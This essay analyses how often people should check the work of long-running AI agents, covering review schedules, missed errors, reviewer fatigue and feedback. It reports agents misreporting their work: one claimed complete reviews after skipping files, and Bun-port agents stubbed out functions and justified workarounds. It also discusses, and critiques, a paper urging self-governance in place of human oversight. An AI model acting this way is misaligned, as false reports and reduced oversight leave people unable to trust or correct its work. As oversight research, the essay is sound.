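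The simulated agents followed fixed sequences of steps with planted errors, and participants repaired an error by marking the first wrong step. This design made the two versions comparable but left out corrections that fail and agents that introduce a new mistake while fixing an old one. The tasks took only about four minutes each. A reviewer who returns to a program after six hours has to remember far more than one who returns to a shopping cart after a minute, so the saving may be larger or smaller on long tasks.

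The 13.54% is also best read as the saving when exactly one error occurs, because the paired trials behind it all contained an error. With the step reliabilities that Zhou and colleagues used to plan the checks, an agent would finish about a third of the tasks without an error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. But some real runs would contain several errors, and first errors would tend to come in the earlier half of the task, where intermediate checks help most.

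The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so the results can't show that the model's placement was better than, say, three evenly spaced checks. Zhou and colleagues examined placement in a simulation, where they ran each of a range of schedules with checks at random steps 5,000 times. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random schedule in all three kinds of task. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks, and less from choosing their exact positions.

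### Should the gaps between checks grow?

In the 40-hour example, equal segments are best because the agent is equally likely to fail in any hour and the reviewer reads only the work done since the last check. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a different answer by changing the assumption about how much effort a review takes.

In one model, an agent builds something in a fixed number of stages, such as the paragraphs of a report, for a person whose intended result it only partly knows. The person can review the work a set number of times. Each review brings the agent's understanding closer to what the person wants, but that understanding becomes less accurate with every stage the agent then completes alone. The aim is to minimize the mismatch between the finished work and the person's intention, plus the burden of the reviews.

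Luo and Ding prove that under their assumptions the gap before each review should be at least as long as the gap before the previous one. For example, suppose a person plans three reviews of a ten-stage job, after stages 4, 7 and 9, so the gaps are 4, 3 and 2. Reversing the gaps to 2, 3 and 4 moves the reviews to stages 2, 5 and 9. The total mismatch stays the same, because the agent still works alone for the same three lengths of time, but the first two reviews now cover shorter drafts. If the effort each review takes is proportional to the number of stages in the draft, the total falls from 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 to 2 + 5 + 9 = 16.

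The result depends on five assumptions:

- What the person wants in future stages does not depend on the drafts that the agent produces between reviews.
- The expected mismatch in a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- A review reduces the mismatch in the newly covered stages to a fixed fraction of what it was.
- The mismatch grows with every stage since the last review.
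- A later review costs more than an earlier one.

The last assumption makes the gaps unequal. When reviewing takes almost no effort, Luo and Ding find that the gaps before reviews should differ by at most one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough with the length of the draft, all the reviews should come one after another in the first few stages. The theorem doesn't constrain the stretch after the last review, and they suggest that in practice people may want to put that review at the end.

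Whether the principle applies to a project therefore depends on how much the reviewer has to reread. Suppose a person checks the 40-hour task every four hours and nothing fails. If reading takes 10% as long as the work itself, reading only the new segment at each check takes four hours in total, while rereading everything so far takes 22 hours. Software developers can often look at only the lines that have changed, but someone reviewing an essay or a system's design may need to read the whole thing to see whether it still fits together.

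Some of the other assumptions are doubtful for long projects. People often discover what they want by seeing a draft. An agent that has received five rounds of feedback probably drifts less than one that has received one round, which would be another reason for later gaps to grow. The third assumption also means that a later review never improves a stage that an earlier review has already covered, so the reviewer rereads old material each time without any benefit. This may make late reviews look worse than they are.

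### How well the two experiments support growing gaps

Luo and Ding tested six check-in schedules on two jobs, each with ten stages. An agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 research papers in one job and built ten web pages in the other. Language models played both the human reviewer and the judge. The reviewer could see the real related-work section, or a document describing the intended page, and sent feedback to the agent. The judge then scored the results from 1 to 10.

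For the related-work sections, the review load in the table is the average number of tokens (word fragments) the reviewer read. For the web pages, it is the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: review load | Web pages: quality | Web pages: review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
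| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

Three reviews improved the work under every schedule, but the evidence about where to put them is much weaker. For the related-work sections, the five schedules with reviews differ by only 0.2 points in quality, which is little more than a standard error. Late reviews did as well as early ones, and the main difference was that they required more reading.

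The schedules differed more on the web pages. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored highest, but the nearly even schedule came close and did better than the other schedule with growing gaps. Waiting until stage 7 gave clearly worse pages than the best schedule, which fits the idea that the agent needs guidance before it has built most of the page. However, there were only ten pages, and the review load was calculated from a formula, not from the time people took to review them.

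The experiments are also a limited test of the theorem. Luo and Ding describe the schedule with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 as uniform, but its gaps are 2, 3 and 3, so it satisfies their principle. The schedule with gaps of 1, 1 and 1 also satisfies it, and only the late schedule, with gaps of 7, 1 and 1, breaks it. The results are evidence against starting reviews very late, but they don't show that growing gaps are better than roughly equal ones.

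Models from computing and from Zhou and colleagues give some independent support for checking less often later in a task. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, later steps took longer to confirm, and the best schedule spaced checks farther apart toward the end. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that a machine should also save its progress less often when its failure rate falls over time. Whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task is still disputed, as the reanalyses of METR's data show.

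### Adjusting the interval as evidence comes in

Even if the failure rate within each task is constant, the reviewer may not know what it is. The agent described earlier has a half-life of 16 hours on the easier half of its tasks and one hour on the harder half. With the same review costs as before, checking every 4.3 hours on an easy task and about every 50 minutes on a hard one minimizes reviewing. The reviewer can't tell at the start whether a task is easy or hard, but the checks provide evidence. After one sound two-hour segment, the chance that the task is easy rises from 50% to 79%, and after two it is 93%. If the first segment fails instead, the chance that the task is hard is 90%.

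This is a reason to start with short segments and lengthen them after successes, regardless of how much work rereading takes. It is also a reason to shorten them again after a failure, which a schedule fixed in advance would not allow.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, provide some evidence that recent errors help predict later ones. They examined 163 coding sessions from five software projects and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents work toward competing objectives. On both datasets, a statistical model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than a similar model without it, and the 90% intervals for the improvement excluded zero. However, the coding data for the final comparison contained only 52 errors, and their labels were provisional. Yan and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory because they had already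 tried other versions of the model.

Errors could cluster because they compound or because some tasks are harder. If they compound, the old interval may still be suitable once the reviewer has fixed the errors and their effects, but if the task is hard, the next check should come sooner. Yan and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Their results on when a person should take over and hand back control come from synthetic experiments that assume supervision reduces the spread of errors.

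### Can frequent intervention make the work worse?

These calculations assume that a check takes time but leaves the agent's ability unchanged. In *The Intervention Penalty* (2026), Ramirez and Plajutin instead propose that frequent human intervention degrades an agent's performance, much as micromanagement does a human worker's. In their simulation, how often people intervened could predict the decline in performance better than the remaining differences in the agents' capability could. They conclude that software teams with capable enough agents should rely on structured self-governance instead of human oversight of individual actions.

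Checking an agent's work could plausibly make it perform worse in some circumstances. An interruption could push useful information out of the agent's context, or a vague comment could lead it to change something that was right. But a simulation can't establish that real agents lose ability when a person looks at their work, or how much they lose, because its results depend on how it represents an interruption. The analogy with human workers is also weak evidence, because people may resent being watched or lose motivation, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same from a program that resumes from a saved state.

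Suppose every check in the 40-hour example lowers the agent's chance of completing the next segment by a fifth. Each segment then takes 1.25 times as many attempts, and review time with two-hour segments rises from 8.5 hours to 10.6. The best interval hardly changes, because checking more often causes more harmful interruptions, but each one spoils less work. A temporary loss of this size would therefore not be a reason to check less often.

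If the agent needs an extra 12 minutes after each check to work out where it was, the segment length that gives the shortest total time rises from 41 minutes to 68. The case for fewer checks would be even stronger if each check permanently raised the agent's failure rate, though starting the agent afresh from the saved files might avoid that.

Existing experiments provide little evidence on whether interruptions themselves harm an agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues' agents followed fixed sequences, so interruptions could not have affected them. Luo and Ding interrupted working agents, and reviewed work scored higher than unreviewed work on both jobs. This suggests that three rounds of informed feedback in ten stages do more good than harm, but every reviewed schedule had the same number of rounds. A better test would give real agents the same total feedback in few or many interruptions,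 and include checks where the reviewer only tells the agent to continue. If performance fell as these empty checks became more frequent, the interruptions themselves would be the likely cause.

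## What happens when reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far assume that a person notices every error at a check-in. Real reviewers miss some errors, which limits how far check-ins can extend an agent's horizon, no matter how often they happen.

### A limit that more frequent checks can't raise

The detection rate, d, is the probability that a reviewer notices an error when a segment contains one. Let q be the probability that the agent gets a segment right, which is 2^(−L/h) if its failure rate is constant. Assume for now that the reviewer never rejects correct work and that nobody catches a missed error later.

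A segment passes review if it is right, which has probability q, or if it is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − d). The agent redoes every other segment from the same starting point. An accepted segment is therefore right with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

The chance that the whole task is right is this probability raised to the power T/L, the number of segments.

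An agent with a half-life of four hours gets a one-hour segment right 84% of the time. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, 98.1% of accepted segments are right, and the pair has about a 47% chance of finishing a 40-hour task correctly. If the reviewer catches half the errors, 91.4% of accepted segments are right, and that chance falls to about 3%. The agent alone would succeed 0.1% of the time.

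Shorter segments help only up to a point. A very short segment contains an error with a probability of about L × (ln 2)/h, and the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − d of those errors. The pair then fails at 1 − d times the agent's own rate, so its half-life approaches

h / (1 − d)

Longer segments always give a shorter half-life than this. On average, the agent makes 2^(L/h) − 1 failed attempts at a segment for each successful one. That number grows faster than L, so longer segments give the reviewer more chances to miss a failure per hour of finished work.

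In the table, each cell gives the pair's half-life and its chance of finishing the 40-hour task correctly.

| Segment length | Reviewer catches 50% of errors | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 6.8 h, 2% | 29 h, 39% | 279 h, 91% |
| 1 h | 7.7 h, 3% | 37 h, 47% | 367 h, 93% |
| 15 min | 7.9 h, 3% | 39 h, 49% | 391 h, 93% |
| Limit as segments shrink | 8 h, 3% | 40 h, 50% | 400 h, 93% |

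If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, shortening segments from four hours to 15 minutes raises the chance of success from 39% to 49% but requires about nine times as many checks. Catching 99% of errors gives a 91% chance of success with four-hour segments.

With perfect checks, the example agent's horizon at 95% reliability grew 135-fold. If the reviewer catches only 90% of errors, the gain is at most tenfold at any reliability, which puts the 95% horizon at about three hours. To finish the 40-hour task 95% of the time, the agent would need a reviewer who catches at least 99.3% of errors. Each time the task doubles in length, the share of errors the reviewer can miss while maintaining that success rate halves.

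A reviewer who misses errors can also look more efficient, because fewer segments go back to the agent. With four-hour segments, a perfect reviewer makes 20 checks on average, while one who catches half of the errors makes about 13.

The limit assumes that d stays the same as segments get shorter. A short segment may be easier to read closely, but some errors only become visible when several segments have to work together.

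### False alarms and errors that surface later

Rejecting a fraction f of sound segments multiplies the limit by 1 − f. If a reviewer who catches 90% of errors also rejects a fifth of the sound segments, the limit falls from 40 hours to 32, because the agent has to redo more work and each redone segment is another chance for an error to get through. Missing errors lowers the limit much more, since missing 20% of them instead of 10% would halve it. Unless reviewing time is very scarce, it is better for a reviewer to reject some sound work than to miss more errors.

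An error that reviewers miss may still come to light when a later test fails or the next segment doesn't fit with the earlier one, so it is too pessimistic to assume that nobody ever catches it. Survival then depends on the share of errors that somebody repairs before they ruin the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error. At every later step, the error has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure, unless the run recovers first. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when the chance of recovery is 25% per step. With that chance of recovery, runs recover from five out of six errors before they cause failure, and the detection formula gives almost the same survival rate when d is 5/6.

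Finding an error late can still mean redoing a lot of work. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 40-hour task, an error at about hour seven would then have roughly 27 hours of work built on it before a symptom appeared. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. But the runs had no human reviewers and all of them failed, so they aren't evidence of how often people rescue a run late.

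A second check also helps only if it can catch errors the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch half of the errors catch 75% together, which doubles the limit in the example from 8 hours to 16. If both checks miss the same errors, they still catch only half. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found clear evidence of independent validation in only four and of recovery in two. The systems may have controls that the documents leave out.

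### What 36 people missed in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch errors that nothing flags. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can be confident while missing defects. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Two tasks had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. Two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had correct code. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

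Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done some checking of their own, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

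| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but the tests may have the same blind spots as the code. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment with coding agents. In 68% of runs, the agent skipped files it had been asked to review, and in 80% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

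If all of an agent's errors were like these silent defects, a detection rate of 39% would limit the pair's half-life to about 1.7 times the agent's own. If half of the errors instead made a test fail and the reviewer caught all of those, the overall detection rate would be about 70% and the limit would be 3.3 times. Automatic tests can therefore lengthen the half-life a lot even when they miss subtle errors.

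Participants resolved 39% of the defects on average, but the rate ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. Self-described beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, so the later rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary work. But another put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The tasks were much shorter than a segment of several hours, and they don't show how well people review work they can't read in one sitting.

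Confidence was a poor predictor of success, but people had some sense of how carefully they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Part of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't measure how much longer a reviewer has to look.

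### When the reviewer's correction is wrong

Errors that reviewers find don't always get fixed. Of the 32 silent defects that participants recognised, four remained unresolved at the end, though this is a very small sample.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors, but one in eight of the corrections leaves the work wrong and nobody checks the repaired segment. Then only about 79% of errors are both caught and fixed, and the limit for the agent with a four-hour half-life falls from 40 hours to about 19. Reviewing the repair as carefully as the original work would recover most of the loss.

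A reviewer can also damage sound work by "correcting" something that was already right, so every check is also a chance to add an error. If the reviewer spoils one sound segment in a hundred and catches 90% of the agent's errors, the chance of finishing the 40-hour task is about 35% with four-hour segments and 36% with two-hour segments, but it falls to 32% with one-hour segments and 10% with 15-minute segments.

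Reviewers are probably most likely to miss errors when the agent's work goes beyond what they know. One participant in the coding study accepted code after understanding its expected output but not all of its implementation. Even experts may miss errors when a task lies slightly outside their expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

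### Habituation and approval fatigue

A reviewer's detection rate may also fall during a project. If it starts at 90% and drops to 80% halfway through the 40-hour task, the pair's best chance of success falls from 50% to 35%.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such a decline in 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had done at least ten of these reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their records to 36.8% in the later part. When the reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the last tenth had 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code than the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general.

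Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But people usually have less to say about work they approve, and better code gives them less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the updates improved the code, much of the same pattern could have appeared even if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors.

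The coding study has more direct evidence on detection, but from very few cases. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. One success may have been enough to relax their attention, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from six people, and participants were about as likely to catch a silent defect before seeing a visible failure as after it. I think these results justify a larger experiment but are too weak to estimate how quickly attention fades.

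In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one of 12 regular AI users said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A reviewer who responds to repeated success by lengthening the segments, but reads each one just as closely, will catch the same share of errors. A reviewer who keeps the same schedule but starts to skim will catch a smaller share, though the supervision will look unchanged because the number of check-ins is the same.

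Requests to approve individual actions can also wear down attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, so they couldn't catch any errors at those checks. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the code inside will do. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong.

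Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem can grow over time, because people who delegate work get less practice at the skills they need to review it. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns other kinds of automation. They suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Rotation might restore attention, but on a long project each new reviewer would have to learn what the agent has already done.

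### Reviewing only the work most likely to be wrong

A person with limited time may do better to review fewer pieces of work carefully. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to test whether an AI agent is reliable enough for a particular job when people review only some of its finished cases. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × v

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and v is the chance that a reviewed case ends up right. R is an average of a and v, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. Chatrath and colleagues assume that v is 90%, and the accepted cases never did better than that in their data. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%.

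Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems, each of which carried out 750 clinical audits. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems searched the patient's records and gave a verdict with a stated confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the verdict, then tested it on the other half. An arrangement qualified at a 76% target if its lower 95% confidence bound was at least 76%.

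OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but they needed different amounts of review to qualify. The formula gives the accuracy of the unreviewed verdicts in the table.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of unreviewed verdicts | about 78% | about 84% |
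| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If clinicians instead chose its cases at random, they would have to review roughly 75% of them to reach the same 85.6%.

The exact share of cases sent to review depends partly on which thresholds are available. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing because Sonnet 5 reached a higher estimated reliability with less review.

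A reviewer who sees few cases has little influence on the outcome. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower confidence bound was 72.5%. Even a perfect reviewer could not have made that arrangement qualify, because too many errors were in unreviewed verdicts.

The assumption about reviewers' accuracy is the weakest part of the evidence, because no clinicians reviewed these cases. The cases sent to review are also likely to be harder than average. By a rough calculation, Sonnet 5 was right on about 46% of them. To get 90% right, clinicians would have to fix about 82% of its wrong verdicts without changing any right ones. If they fixed only 39%, the rate at which the programmers resolved silent defects, about 67% of the reviewed cases would end up right, just below the level Sonnet 5's arrangement needs to qualify. Clinicians may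 do much better than the programmers did in a short experiment, but the assumption needs testing before anyone relies on the result.

READY's clinical test also covers only finished cases, and each case stands alone, unlike the segments of a long project. If a project had ten segments, each with an independent 85.6% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 21%.

Chatrath and colleagues could compare many thresholds using the same saved runs because a review after the agent has finished doesn't change what the agent did. A check-in during the work affects everything that follows, so testing such a policy, they note, requires running or simulating the agent with the check-ins in place.

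## What a correction adds that a retry does not

A person who finds an error at a check-in can respond in several ways. Suppose an agent has spent four hours on a sales report and has treated the German branch's figures as dollars when they are in euros. The person could restore the copy saved before the mistake, which removes the damage but gives the agent no new information. They could tell the agent which currency the branch uses, which supplies information it lacked. Or they could convert the figures by hand, which does part of the task for the agent, so part of the gain is the person's own work.

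Restoring the copy and retrying is enough when the agent failed by chance, for example by reading the wrong column once. But if the files don't show which currency the branch uses, the agent can only succeed by guessing, and another attempt will probably fail too.

### Why ten attempts may not be enough

If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each segment on every attempt, it will solve about 99.9% of segments within ten attempts.

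Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the segments and 10% of the time on the other half. Its success rate on a first attempt is still 50%. Ten attempts solve nearly all the easy segments but only 65% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9^10), or 83% overall. Reaching 99.9% overall would take up to about 60 attempts per segment. In a project with ten segments, each equally likely to be easy or hard, an agent allowed up to ten attempts per segment has a 15% chance of finishing. That chance would be 99% if every segment had a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

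Nine in ten failed first attempts are on hard segments, where the agent has a 10% chance of success, so a retry after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time overall. A correction can improve those odds if, for example, the person explains the mistake after the first failure and this raises the agent's chance on a hard segment to 90%.

| Procedure | Easy segments solved | Hard segments solved | All segments solved |
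|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Two attempts, no correction | 99% | 19% | 59% |
| Ten attempts, no correction | almost 100% | 65% | 83% |
| Two attempts with a correction between them | 99% | 91% | 95% |

These figures assume that somebody recognises the right attempt. If a reviewer catches only 90% of errors, each retry is also another chance to accept a wrong answer. With up to ten attempts at a hard segment, the reviewer accepts a right answer 46% of the time, accepts a wrong one 42% of the time, and rejects all ten attempts 12% of the time. With one correction and a second attempt, the reviewer accepts a right answer 83% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time.

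### Experiments with feedback from people

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how human feedback affected AI agents' work on 322 jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do through Upwork, the online marketplace that employs the researchers. The jobs were simple and well defined, and ranged from translation to engineering. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, graded the agents' work against them and explained their verdicts. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion rated critical or important. An agent that failed could try once more using the written feedback.

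| Model | Complete on first attempt | Complete after feedback and a second attempt | Second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Some failed jobs never got a second attempt, so the overall gains could have been slightly larger. In engineering and architecture, the category with the most jobs, feedback raised Gemini's completion rate from 33% to 56% and GPT-5's from 30% to 51%, but Claude's only from 56% to 60%.

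UpBench did not test agents that retried without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the freelancers' feedback. In the example with easy and hard segments, 18% of failures succeed on a plain retry, about the same share as succeeded after feedback in UpBench. The example's numbers are invented, but it shows that a retry alone could produce a gain of this size. The feedback in UpBench also told agents which of the grader's criteria they had missed, which is more precise help than most clients would give.

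Yi and colleagues also consider when feedback is worth its cost. If a failed job is worth nothing, feedback is worth paying for when the job's value exceeds the extra cost divided by the increase in the success rate. For example, if reviewing and redoing added $5 to the average cost of a job, GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points would justify it for jobs worth more than about $36.

### Experiments that withhold information

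With a simulated user, researchers can control exactly what the agent doesn't know. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 software issues that human annotators had judged sufficiently specified, and used a language model to remove much of the detail. Agents attempted the full issues, the shortened ones, and the shortened ones with a simulated user who could answer questions. GPT-4o played the user and was told to answer only from the full text.

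Agents that could ask questions solved up to 74% more of the shortened issues than agents working without answers. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The gain depends on how much information the researchers removed. Their shortened issues had fewer code snippets and error messages than the vague issues real users write, so answers may have helped more than they usually would.

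The simulated user could also tell the agent which files needed changing, so some of its answers replaced work that an agent can do itself by searching the code.

| Model | Solved without asking for file locations | Solved after getting file locations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | 52% |

The agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two columns may differ in difficulty. Sonnet 3.5 also got file locations for only 9% of its issues. But the smaller differences for the two stronger models make sense if better agents need less help with work they can do themselves. Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code again after the user had told it where to look.

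In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent receives missing information partway through a task. They rewrote 165 web tasks to leave a necessary detail out of the opening request, then supplied it when the agent was about 60% of the way through its original run. The message didn't reset the agent or the websites, so any improvement came from the information, not from restoring an earlier state.

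When the message added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 without it. Mistral Large 3 improved from 14 to 36. Across all six models, 271 of the 885 runs that failed without the message succeeded with it. Of the 105 that succeeded without it, 20 failed with it, though some of those may have failed by chance. The other 614 runs failed either way, so having the necessary information was often not enough.

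Information also seems to help less when it arrives gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user started with an incomplete request, inspected the agent's files and revealed further requirements in stages. This roughly halved the strongest models' success rates on the same programming tasks. The agents recovered most of what the user wanted, but they still introduced bugs, forgot requirements and struggled to keep the code correct as feedback accumulated. A person who already knows a requirement should therefore give it at the start instead of saving it for a check-in.

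### Does the user's expertise matter?

If corrections help by supplying what an agent lacks, people who know more about a task should get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks for this pattern in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task, from novice to expert. For example, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

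Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. The rates in the table are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
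| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed without writing any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may provide most of the benefit. Knowing how to program seems to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

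Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. This suggests that experts' advantage came mostly from directing the work rather than doing it themselves.

The study can't show that expertise caused the better results. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. If the agent struggled to understand a request, that could both make the user look like a novice and make the session more likely to fail. Experts may also be more likely to run tests or to say when the result is right, which would raise their verified success rate even if their work were no better. However, experts' troubled sessions involved tasks worth about twice as much as novices', so experts may have recovered more often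 despite harder problems.

### How one engineer directed the rewriting of Bun

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the fixes.

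Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

| Stage | Problem or decision | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How patterns in Zig should look in Rust | Discussed them with Claude for about three hours, then read the resulting guide |
| Trial | Whether the guide worked | Had the agents convert three files before attempting all 1,448 |
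| First full run | Agents were overwriting each other's work | Stopped them using the commands responsible, resumed the run and split it into four separate copies of the code |
| Compiling | Agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds | Told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds |
| Testing | Demanding tests crashed the machine | Limited the memory and processing power that tests could use, though it still crashed several times |
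| Final review | Whether the test results could be trusted | Checked that the tests were really running and compared much of the old and new code |

Sumner's policy was to fix the process that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand. The rule against workarounds, for example, applied to everything the agents wrote afterwards, not just to one file. A small amount of this kind of help can let agents finish longer projects because it lowers the failure rate in all the remaining segments, while a retry affects only one.

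Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. He gives no total for his own hours, but even 12 hours a day for 11 days would be about 2% of three working years. The 2% leaves out the earlier human work that made the port possible. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and its test suite made about 1.4 million checks on one of the supported systems. Most projects have no specification or tests this complete.

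Even so, 19 known errors got past the tests and the reviewing agents. In one case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. Sumner says all 19 have since been fixed.

The account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, and nobody ran the agents without Sumner's corrections for comparison. Willison (2026) found 563 names of Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. That supports the claim that the new version is in use but doesn't show how good that version is.

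### Research agents that received criticism but no direction

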